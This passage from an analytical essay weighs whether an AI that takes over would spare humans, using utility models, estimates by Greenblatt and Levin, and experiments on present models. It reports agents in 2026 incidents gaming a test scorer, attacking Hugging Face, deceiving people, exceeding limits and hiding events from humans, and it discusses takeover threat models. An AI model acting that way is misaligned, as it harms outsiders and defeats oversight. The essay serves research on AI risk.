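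The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is, and small risks can accumulate. If each action carried a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a quantilizer that made a million decisions could cause one. Harder problems also require a smaller *q*. If the worker would find a certain cure only once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer would need a *q* of about one in a trillion to find it reliably. The bound would then be a trillion times the worker's risk, which is no protection unless that risk was below one in a trillion.

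Taylor's design is therefore a counterexample to the claim that any superhuman AI must be a maximizer, but it becomes less safe as the problems get harder. Yudkowsky expects companies to profit most from AIs that solve the hardest problems. A company that used quantilizers with a moderate *q* would get weaker results than a competitor that used maximizers.

### What messy AIs would build

AIs may design successors that are much more thorough optimizers than they are. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, thinks this prospect could preserve a slight concern for humans rather than erase it. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he points out that the first AIs able to develop technology without human help would face the same danger we do, since a superintelligence might not respect its makers' interests. He thinks these AIs may take the danger more seriously than we have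 as they become wiser than humans. If enough influential AIs agreed, they could hold back superintelligence for decades, until they knew how to build it safely.

The first AIs could then give the superintelligence aims that they endorsed. Nesov says that a superintelligence can optimize the world without imposing values on everyone in it, because leaving existing beings some autonomy is also an aim it can pursue. Suppose that the first AIs were about as reluctant to let humanity die out as people would be to let an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses die out, if saving it were safe and took trivial resources. They would build this reluctance into their successors. If they were also competent enough to stop their descendants' values from drifting, the reluctance would last indefinitely.

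This is a reply to Yudkowsky's example of the lazy person with the genies. A messy AI that builds a maximizer has to choose the maximizer's goal. If the AI has scruples, it has a reason to include them in that goal, because a maximizer without them would do things the AI objects to. So an AI could build a world optimizer that isn't indifferent.

One commenter thought the pause unlikely and expected any real AGI to want faster progress. The commenter argued that many humans are committed to their present values, but that we have no reason to expect an AI to prefer its current trained values to the better values of a smarter successor. Nesov recognizes that a reckless company, whether humans or AIs control it, might build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to do it safely. Even if his AIs wanted a successor to share their scruples, they would have to solve the technical problem of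 making it do so, which Yudkowsky and Soares think humans are failing to solve.

Nesov accepts that his argument depends on the first AIs having at least a little concern for people. In the comments, he says that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and restart humanity later from genetic data and Internet archives. If people did survive, he expects them to be permanently without power, with only a tiny share of the universe's resources.

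### Byrnes's case for ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a superintelligence built without new safety techniques would be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies, and would lie and steal whenever that served its goals. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he agrees that it would be strange to expect this of a random object, but an AI that could found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, would not be one. Something has to explain how it finds actions that work, and he believes only two explanations are possible in practice.

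An AI can choose actions by consequentialism, searching for ones that will fulfil its desires about the future, or by imitation, predicting what a skilled human would do and doing the same. Byrnes thinks consequentialism makes an AI ruthless by default, because researchers design planning and reinforcement learning algorithms to maximize an objective by any available means. If the objective is for a person to be happy, the AI may drug the person by force. If the designers penalize lying, the AI may learn only to avoid getting caught. Evolution kept most humans from being ruthless by giving them social instincts, but Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do the same for an AI.

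Imitation doesn't make an AI ruthless, because the people it imitates mostly aren't. Byrnes thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, so their good behaviour so far doesn't surprise him. But he doesn't think imitation can produce a superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of AIs in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar situation invented language and science and built a $100 trillion economy, though nobody gave them new training data. Byrnes argues that unless the AIs chose which new ideas to keep by how well they worked, errors would build up until the whole system failed. Over the centuries, what the AIs had learned from human writing would matter less and less.

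He concludes that either language models will never reach superintelligence and some other kind of AI will, or developers will make language models so consequentialist that they become ruthless too.

A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, so evidence that their abilities come mainly from imitation may soon be out of date. The commenter also suggested that an AI that starts by imitating humans could become a consequentialist with human-like goals. The commenter argued that if language models in the sealed box made less progress than humans would, this would show that they imitate humans imperfectly, not that an AI that properly imitated human learning would be ruthless. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but that it can't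 imitate how Joe changes during that month well enough to learn an entirely new subject the same way.

Despite these objections, the commenter thought that developers who built an AI capable of such progress would probably make it ruthless by accident, unless they knew exactly what they were doing or were very lucky.

A ruthless AI also doesn't have to be a world optimizer. Byrnes says he would be happy to have ruthless AIs that play chess or design chips, since their objectives are narrow. The AIs in the sealed box could not be so narrow, because they would have to choose their own problems for thousands of years. This makes his argument strongest for AIs that have to run a whole civilization. But humanity is the only population known to have built one, and most humans had social instincts throughout. Consequentialism strong enough to build a civilization can therefore exist alongside some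 care for others, although an AI would have to get something like those instincts from training, whereas humans had them from the start.

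## How a slight concern turns into resources, or fails to

An AI in control of the solar system might care slightly about people, because of its training or because somebody pays it to, and still let them die. Two AIs could both prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but only one might give up anything to keep people alive. That would depend on how each AI weighs people against everything else it wants.

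Let *R* be the AI's resources and *cR* the amount it would lose by sparing people. The earlier estimates put *c* at about a billionth or less. If *c* is 10⁻⁹, an AI that can reach 10²¹ stars would lose a trillion of them.

### Four forms of preference

The simplest AI values each unit of resources at *v*, however many it already has, and adds a fixed value *w* if humanity survives. Sparing people gives it *v*(1 − *c*)*R* + *w*, and killing them gives it *vR*, so it spares them only if

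*w* > *vcR*.

The right side grows with the AI's wealth. Suppose that human survival is worth a thousand stars to it. If it could reach only the Milky Way's roughly 10¹¹ stars, it would lose 100 stars by sparing people, so it would spare them. If it could reach 10²¹ stars, it would lose a trillion by sparing them, so it would let them die, even though it cares about them as much as before.

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave illustrative numbers for an AI like this. It loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and can get 1,000 units from each star. Killing eight billion people is therefore as bad for it as losing eight million stars, and the reader concluded that it would slow its expansion to spare them. But at Ord's rate, an AI that can reach 10²¹ stars loses eight million of them for about every 20 minutes it delays. With these numbers, it would leave people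 the Sun, since that is only one star, but it wouldn't delay its expansion by an hour to spare them.

A delay loses the AI a share of everything it can reach, while the Sun is only one star no matter how many resources the AI gains.

An AI with diminishing returns behaves differently. Suppose that it spends *h* on people and the rest on its other aims, and maximizes a weighted sum of logarithms:

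*U* = *α* ln *h* + (1 − *α*) ln(*R* − *h*).

One more unit spent on people adds *α*/*h* to this total and takes away (1 − *α*)/(*R* − *h*). The two are equal when *h* = *αR*, so the AI spends the share *α* on people whether it owns one galaxy or a billion. People survive if

*α* ≥ *c*.

They get ten times what they need if *α* is 10⁻⁸, but only a tenth of what they need if it is 10⁻¹⁰. That tenth might be enough for brain scans but not for a habitable Earth.

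A satiable preference makes sparing people easier still. Suppose that the AI's other aims need *K* units of resources and gain nothing from more. Any positive *w* is then enough to save people, provided that

(1 − *c*)*R* ≥ *K*.

An AI that wants one galaxy full of paperclips and can reach ten billion galaxies loses nothing it wants by waiting a month to spare people. An AI whose satisfaction approaches a limit without reaching it loses very little. For example, its score might be *R*/(*R* + *K*), where *R* is the number of stars it controls, *K* is a constant, and 1 would be complete satisfaction. If sparing people reduces *R* by a small fraction *c*, the score falls by about *cK*/*R* when *R* is much larger than *K*. With *c* at 10⁻⁹, *K* at 10¹¹ stars and *R* at 10²¹, the loss is about 10⁻¹⁹, and it shrinks as *R* grows.

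Yudkowsky and Soares object in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another part of their book's online supplement, that a person's need for oxygen is satiable but their wish to make the world better isn't, so their preferences as a whole aren't satiable either. As before, one preference without a limit is enough if the AI adds its preferences up. The first formula then applies, and *w* has to exceed whatever that preference could gain from a trillion stars. Satiable preferences may still be common one at a time. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when this is cheap, so as not to make an enemy of it needlessly. (Redwood is the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works.)

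Finally, an AI might follow a rule against killing. It would discard every plan that kills people and choose the best of the rest, regardless of *c*. It would spare people even if doing so took half of the resources it could reach. However, how well the rule protected people would depend on how the AI interpreted it. Almost any large project carries some risk of killing somebody, so the AI would need a limit on how much risk it may take. The rule might also allow it to prevent births, and humanity would then die out in little more than a century.

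| Form of preference | The AI spares people if | Effect of greater wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value for each unit of resources and for human survival | *w* > *vcR* | Makes sparing them less likely |
| Fixed shares | *α* ≥ *c* | None |
| Satiable | *w* > 0 and (1 − *c*)*R* ≥ *K* | Makes sparing them more likely |
| Rule against killing | Sparing them is possible at all | None |

### Peaches and apples

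Greenblatt's argument in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* relies on an AI being willing to give up a tiny share of its resources. A commenter objected that caring slightly doesn't imply this willingness. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1 percent of the time. Even someone who likes a little variety might buy their five favourite fruits and never buy apples, their tenth favourite. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy, and the commenter thought an AI would give up that much only if it had strongly diminishing returns or a special taste for variety.

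Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference. By slight caring, he means that the AI will spend between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources, even if it learns that it has enough for this share to achieve a great deal. He granted that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans alive, since to it they just happened to be using the matter first. But he thinks people often have other kinds of motives. He says even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

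This answer makes his argument valid but leaves open how likely an AI is to care in shares. The reader thought shares described some human behaviour well, and also minds that work like a parliament, but were a bad fit for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning. Such training usually adds up rewards, which resembles the first formula, though an AI need not end up valuing what its training added up.

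Another commenter dismissed the idea that a superintelligence would have human-like scope insensitivity, the tendency to care little about how large a quantity is. In a survey from the early 1990s, people offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. The commenter thought that a mind that was insensitive to scope in general would lose many of its abilities.

That may be true of a mind that misjudges quantities, but an AI can count stars accurately and still value each additional one less than the last. Researchers writing for Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, point out that diminishing marginal utility is compatible with maximizing expected utility. Logarithmic utility doesn't make an AI bad at acquiring resources either. When the AI divides its resources optimally, *U* equals ln *R* plus a constant, so it handles its total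 wealth like a gambler who maximizes the expected logarithm of their money. John Kelly showed in 1956 that this strategy makes a gambler's money grow fastest in the long run.

There is some evidence that as human societies grow richer, their charitable giving grows in proportion. Americans have given about 2 percent of their country's output to charity for roughly fifty years, while that output has more than tripled after inflation. But the 2 percent is an average over many people and causes, and a single AI might not behave like a nation.

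The same quantity of resources can look enormous or trivial depending on whether the AI cares about absolute amounts or shares of the total. One commenter estimated that advanced computers could do 10³⁵ operations per second for each kilogram of matter. If a person needs 100 times their own weight in matter to live comfortably, the AI gives up about 10³⁹ operations for each second the person lives, which the commenter equated to three billion years of work by all of today's computers. He thought this ruled out keeping anyone alive in a physical body. But the matter he allowed for all eight billion people is only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass, which an AI that cared about shares could easily spare.

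Raymond Arnold (Raemon), whose question lsusr had objected to, described two other ways an AI might care about people without saving them. In the first, it cares at least as much about a vast number of other things. If it divided its resources equally among two billion causes, each would get half a billionth, which is half of what sparing humanity takes in this example. In the second, it chooses the best use for each block of resources separately. Like the apples, humanity would be a candidate every time and would never win. Arnold thought Greenblatt had given no good reason to consider a fixed share noticeably more likely than either alternative. He would put the chance that an AI's own niceness saves people at 25 percent at most, and his personal estimate was much lower.

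The reader who raised the fruit example also doubted that a slight preference would survive a long plan. Suppose an AI is more likely to choose options it values more, but doesn't always choose the best one. If sparing Earth took one decision, the AI might sometimes spare it even if it preferred something else. But if it had to renew the decision a thousand times, with a 99 percent chance of sticking to it each time, it would spare Earth to the end in only about one of 23,000 attempts. An AI could avoid this by binding itself at the start, as people do when they put money into a trust, but it would have to care enough to do that.

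### What the share would buy

Even an AI that reserves a share for people might spend it on something they would not want. Soares (So8res) replied to Greenblatt that weak preferences about humans would probably get distorted, and that something other than the people who exist now would probably satisfy those preferences better.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supposes, for the sake of argument, that an AI picks up a preference for free people getting what they want, as one of millions or billions of preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other preferences would affect how the AI pursued this one. They also distinguish giving an AI all human values at a low weight from giving it only some of them. An AI with all of them might turn to humanity once it had satisfied its other aims. But if it lacked even one, such as a liking for novelty, it might repeat one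 excellent day forever.

In the formula with logarithms, *α* reserves a share of resources for whatever the preference is about, which may not be the people now alive. If the AI gets slightly more satisfaction per unit from an altered kind of human, the fruit problem arises again within that share, and all of it goes to the altered humans. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that the AI might settle for something that takes even fewer resources, as a child who wants a pet may be happy with a plush toy. Another noted that if the AI also cared about whales and chimpanzees, protecting everyone it cared about would take far more resources, which would raise *c*.

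Greenblatt thinks that respect for what existing intelligent beings want is a fairly natural motive, and that ordinary commercial training is reasonably likely to produce a little of it. One critic called this motive a very narrow target and said that if AIs had a decent chance of acquiring it, people would have solved 90 percent of the alignment problem. Greenblatt answered that humans give the motive some weight even though it is narrow. The critic then asked whether alignment would be fairly easy if Greenblatt were right, since developers would only have to amplify the caring. That doesn't follow, because they would first have to find the motive among the others and distinguish it from close imitations. But Greenblatt's argument does require the motive, however weak, to be about what existing beings want.

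### Whether an upload has survived

An AI could also satisfy a preference about people without keeping their bodies alive. It might scan everyone's brain, destroying it in the process, and run the scan as software, called an upload. Some philosophers think the original person would survive this if their memories and character continued, while others think the same living body or brain has to continue.

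For everyone alive today, mind and body go together, so an AI's training may never have settled which of them it cares about. If it cares about minds, it could see uploading people as a way to rescue them. A person who identifies with their body would see uploading as being killed and replaced by a copy. One commenter thought many religious people would prefer an ordinary death to being uploaded.

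Greenblatt's test is whether the person would, on reflection, accept being uploaded. Arnold pointed out that an AI could force people to choose between death, a poor life in a shelter and a life a thousand times better as an upload. Most would choose uploading, but he considered this ambiguous consent at best. He also thought an AI might reasonably claim to know better than people do what they would want after a month of thought. But if that month comes after the scan, the upload does the thinking. It might be glad to exist, but a mere copy would be glad too, so its approval can't show that the original person survived.

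An AI might store a scan of a person and never run it. Greenblatt agrees that an upload paused forever is dead, but expects that an AI with any motive to run uploads would do so, because running a few would take almost no resources on a cosmic scale. An AI that kept people only for sale might have no such motive until a buyer appeared. Arnold thinks storage would suit such an AI, because it could offer scans to the widest range of buyers and rebuild people later. It would lose only the few buyers who insisted that the original people had lived on without interruption.

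Soares thinks most plans to sell copies of people to aliens would involve a step most people would call death. He asks what we should say if the AI sells several copies of the same person, if nobody runs a copy until billions of years later, or if the aliens distort the copy's mind before running it. He is happy to acknowledge these cases, but considers them too exotic and too much like death to mention every time he warns people of the danger.

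Greenblatt doesn't think the definition changes his estimates much. Gathering people into shelters would delay the AI's expansion, but he guesses that gathering them to scan their brains would delay it by a similar amount. Letting the survivors keep a star afterwards would take almost no additional resources. An AI that wanted to respect people's wishes could therefore keep them physically alive with little more time and resources than it would need to upload them. Arnold's seller would have no reason to do even that little extra unless a buyer asked for it.

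### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI that takes over has at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 percent. This includes payment by others as well as the AI's own concern. He thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI is impatient, is racing against other AIs or never gets round to acting on it. People and organisations, he notes, are very bad at carrying out tiny, cheap priorities unrelated to their other work. Multiplying gives

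0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or about a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and suffices. He adds a 30 percent chance of a motive worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which would overcome most of these obstacles, and some chance that the AI doesn't want rapid industrial growth. He ends with about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

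A slight concern would do little to prevent deaths from other causes. Greenblatt allows a 4 percent chance of extinction because the AI actively wants to kill people or do something to them that amounts to killing them. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone. Altogether, he estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is

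0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

All of these probabilities are judgments, and Greenblatt himself calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

The result depends most on the 85 percent. The reader who valued people against stars put the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If we use 12 percent instead of 85 and keep the other factors the same, the chance that a small motive saves people from industrial expansion falls from 68 percent to about 10. The dispute about peaches and apples also affects the 85 percent, because Greenblatt doesn't count an AI as having a small motive unless it will spend a share of its resources.

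He later became somewhat less optimistic. He put the chance that an AI would care enough by itself to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive at about 35 percent. He put the chance that trade would provide enough incentive at 75 percent, assuming the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad to them, to about 35 percent. He raised the chance that it would cause something effectively like extinction from 15 to about 25 percent, and said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction explained much of the change.

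If care and trade were independent and the conditions for trade always held, at least one of them would provide a motive 84 percent of the time, close to his original figure. If the conditions held only half the time, this would fall to about 59 percent. But care and trade are not independent. Arnold suggested that both depend on how natural niceness is, and Greenblatt agreed that if humans on reflection wouldn't care about rescuing other humans, he would expect less from both AIs and buyers.

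In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* on LessWrong, Levin expects either few deaths or nearly total extinction. Greenblatt's middle cases require an AI that cares enough to leave some people alive but not enough to avoid killing billions along the way, and Levin thinks few AIs would fall in that range. He argues that people would fight if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and that they would either win early or give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its choices by how many galaxies it would lose, since today's AIs often seem to act irrationally when they defy people.

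Levin gives a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people on average. That figure matches a calculation in which the first 37 percentage points are all the takeovers there are, and half of humanity dies in the middle group:

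(29 + 0.5 × 8) / 37 ≈ 0.89.

On that reading, he leaves out any takeover in which almost everyone lives, which is the outcome slight care is supposed to make possible. If such takeovers made up 10 of the other 63 points, the average would fall to about 70 percent.

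## What present AI systems show

Greenblatt's and Levin's percentages are judgments, because nobody has seen a superintelligence decide what to do with weaker beings. But researchers can test today's AI systems, and the results bear on two of the disputed points: whether AIs behave more like world optimizers as they become more capable, and whether they give any weight to beings that can't reward or punish them. Nearly all the tests use large language models.

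### Whether models have consistent preferences

A world optimizer needs fairly consistent preferences about states of the world. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for such preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked each model which outcome it would prefer in many pairs, presenting each pair in both orders.

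They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for changeable answers. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the model picks each outcome half the time, and its choice becomes more predictable as they move apart. Larger models fitted this formula better. They also had fewer cycles like the one in the money pump. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 percent.

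Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option to which they assigned the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. They were more opposed than smaller models to having their preferences changed, as Omohundro would expect, but they also tended to dislike outcomes that gave them coercive power. An AI that wanted resources for their own sake, or for some unlimited project, would have less reason to object to that kind of power.

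In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves little. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A medicine, for example, might range from slightly relieving symptoms to curing the disease. If a model prefers the original medicine to some other outcome, it should also prefer a better version to that outcome. They compared each of 100 such sets with 30 fixed statements and counted how often a model's preference never weakened as the outcome improved.

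| Model | Consistent without reasoning | Consistent with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model was more consistent when it reasoned before answering, but the largest model was less consistent than the mid-sized one. The test is strict because one small reversal anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. A model with an independent 95 percent chance of avoiding a reversal at each of the six steps would pass only about 74 percent of the time. The test is lenient in another way, because a model that gives the same answer for all seven versions passes.

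Forced choices can also make a model's preferences look firmer than they are. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the situation. Depending on the model, 48.2 to 100 percent of stated preferences were neutral. Companies train models not to take sides on contentious questions, so some of these answers may hide a preference. But others may be real gaps in preference, like those Thornley hopes to use to make AIs accept shutdown.

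Even a consistent ranking might not affect what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted rankings correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. But when the paper used these rankings in behavioural experiments, it found a gap between them and the models' behaviour. A world optimizer's preferences have to guide its actions, so this gap counts against treating the rankings as an optimizer's goals.

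### Systematic and random errors

An AI could also fail to be a world optimizer because it can't pursue any aim steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, while one whose answers change between attempts has variance. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. A powerful AI whose errors were mostly bias might steadily pursue the wrong goal, but if its errors were mostly variance, it would be more likely to cause something like an industrial accident.

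Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was random, even when comparing long and short attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, though that trend was noisy.

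A model can become more reliable even as random error makes up a larger share of its total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 25 percent. If a larger model reduces these to 0.02 and 0.03, its incoherence rises to 60 percent, although its total error is only an eighth as large. The larger model could pursue most goals better than the smaller one.

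In a more direct test, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, consistent error (bias) fell faster than inconsistent error (variance). The researchers infer that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps. This is some evidence that an AI doesn't automatically become a steady optimizer as it grows.

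But the tests had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing in any important way. They warn that if it had, bias could come to dominate as models improved. Yudkowsky and Byrnes worry about training that does reward the wrong thing. The models tested also date from 2025 and predate the systems in the incidents described below.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of answers from o4-mini, the variance, or random part of the error, was roughly inversely proportional to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. An AI usually can't average its actions in the world, because many of them are irreversible. But many AIs that check one another's work might pursue an aim more steadily than any of them could alone.

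### Persistence in the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's o1, Yudkowsky's example of tenacity from 2024, was working alone. An incident in July 2026 involved far more AIs and lasted for days. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and had meant to keep them apart. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

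The agents were trying to pass their tests. Many had tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve in the intended way. They already had a way to produce the answers, but believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. METR understands that OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed without the attack.

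METR used an AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restoring or replacing the software they were testing | 25 |
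| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, two thirds of the agents sought general resources, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, but they did so to pass a test.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the incident was much more serious than earlier cases of AIs cheating on tests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that compared with cases from six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She bases this on the number of agents, their cooperation, the length of their plans and their attempts to deceive the scorer. She thinks another advance of the same size could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, which might grow into a takeover. One commenter suggested more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete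 its task and found communication and concealment useful.

These views are compatible, because an agent can use a thousand allies and another company's computers to pursue a goal as small as passing one test. The incident is therefore good evidence that present agents can be persistent and ambitious in their choice of means, but weak evidence that they have large goals of their own. An agent's behavior after it was sure of passing would be more informative, because a world optimizer would keep acquiring resources, while an agent that only wanted to pass would have no reason to.

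One agent came close to being such a case. It was more than 90 percent sure that the scorer would accept the basic form of its answer. It considered a further trick to improve its chances but dropped the idea because the trick was more likely to spoil its result than to help. Unlike Bostrom's AI with its 32 paperclips, it stopped, but it did so because the next step was risky. It might have continued if it had found a safe one.

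Some agents also gave up their chance of passing to get information for the others, and several of them ended their own runs early. Unlike Omohundro's chess-playing robot, these agents accepted something like being switched off when they thought it would help the group. So an AI might be able to be part of a persistent group without a strong wish to preserve itself.

The incident also complicates the picture in *The Hot Mess of AI*. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in, which looks more like a systematic error than a random one. But the agents were not independent. They read one another's messages, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds, and they also corrected one another's mistakes. The roughly 1,200 agents that used the board were also at most about 6 percent of those OpenAI had started.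 OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

A second incident happened later that month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. AISI has found no resulting harm.

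Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. By this count, about 21 percent of Mythos 5's 43 runs included one of these actions, compared with about 3 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs and none of the 44 runs with other models. However, most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents used what it had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent.

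AISI concludes that the agents acted this way to complete the task. A faulty prompt sometimes made it appear that no permitted solution existed. In other runs the agents had the instructions they needed and still went beyond the limits, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI had also switched off some of the companies' safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. These runs, like the July attack on Hugging Face, show that an agent can treat people as obstacles or tools while it pursues a narrow goal, but not that it would seek the Sun's energy once it had finished.

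### How the agents treated outsiders

The attack on Hugging Face also provides some evidence about concern for others, because the agents had little to gain from the company's goodwill. METR found that they often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some considered whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another continued the attack but avoided shutting down or deleting the company's machines. A third vetoed a plan to send a real person a misleading request.

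This resembles slight care in some respects. The agents' concern led them to avoid a few harms that were easy to avoid, but they usually set it aside when the attack seemed useful for the task. METR also found that between three and six agents considered telling a human what was happening, but none did.

The agents were more generous to one another. Those that gave up their own chance of passing often could not be repaid, because their runs were about to end. But some believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose, and others gave in to pressure. The agents they helped had similar tasks and were often copies of the same model. If such agents ran the world, AIs might help one another a great deal and still leave no place for people.

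### Dividing money with someone who can't respond

Economists measure this kind of generosity more cleanly with the dictator game. One player receives money and decides how much to give another, who has no say and can't retaliate. In a 2011 review of more than a hundred experiments, Christoph Engel found that people give about 28 percent on average, and that more than a third give nothing.

In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues gave ChatGPT an imaginary $100 to divide. The version based on GPT-4 usually gave away half, which is more than people typically give. Christiano thinks a billionth of a superintelligence's resources would be enough to keep people alive, and half is 500 million times that share. But the model had no use for the money, so it lost nothing by giving it away. It was also trained on a great deal of text in which an equal split is the fair answer, and may have been repeating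 that answer.

The wording of the prompt can completely change the result. In a 2023 experiment, the economist John Horton told a GPT-3 model in one sentence that it cared only about fairness, only about the total payment or only about itself. Its choices between divisions of money changed to match. Mei and colleagues also found that asking a model to explain its choice, or to answer as a member of some profession, could change how it played. If one sentence can make a generous player selfish, the game is better evidence of the character the model is playing than of any lasting preference.

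How much a model gives can also depend on the recipient. Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich reported in 2023 that the most capable OpenAI model they tested shared money at rates similar to people's. It gave substantially less to the experimenter or an anonymous charity than to other AIs. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's choices likewise implied that it valued the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans. These are separate experiments on old models, but like the July incident, they suggest that an AI could be generous to those who can't repay it and still care little about people.

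A newer method may help separate a model's preferences from its mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models 15 kinds of choice task, including tests of social and environmental preferences, and fits one utility function to all the answers. The method assumes that the more a model values an option, the more likely it is to choose it, but that it sometimes answers at random. Repeated unfair splits across many tasks would then count as a preference, though a single one might count as a mistake.

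### Concern for animals

Animals are a closer comparison to humans facing a superintelligence, because they can't bargain with the AI or complain about its answers. AnimalHarmBench tests language models with 1,850 questions based on Reddit posts and 2,500 artificial questions covering 50 kinds of animal. Other language models judge whether each answer makes harm to animals more or less likely. Results published in 2025 differed between models, kinds of animal and situations.

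Also in 2025, Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues tested models for speciesism, giving a being less moral weight because of its species. On their 1,003-item benchmark, the models were good at recognising speciesist statements but rarely condemned them. In questionnaires, the models expressed slightly less speciesism than people did, yet they chose to save one human over several animals more often than people did.

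The models' answers also depended on the kind of animal. When asked to write texts justifying harm to animals, the models often did so for farmed animals but refused for others. This resembles the human pattern described earlier, in which people protect pets and pay for factory farms. The simplest explanation is that the models learned it from human writing.

The models also tended to save an animal over a human when the researchers described the animal as more mentally capable. They seemed to weigh mental ability more heavily than species. A superintelligence that followed this principle would put itself and other AIs ahead of people. But the models were choosing which of two beings to save. An AI that ranked humans below itself could still leave them a billionth of its resources, just as someone who would save a child before a dog can still feed the dog.

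### Why these results say little about a superintelligence

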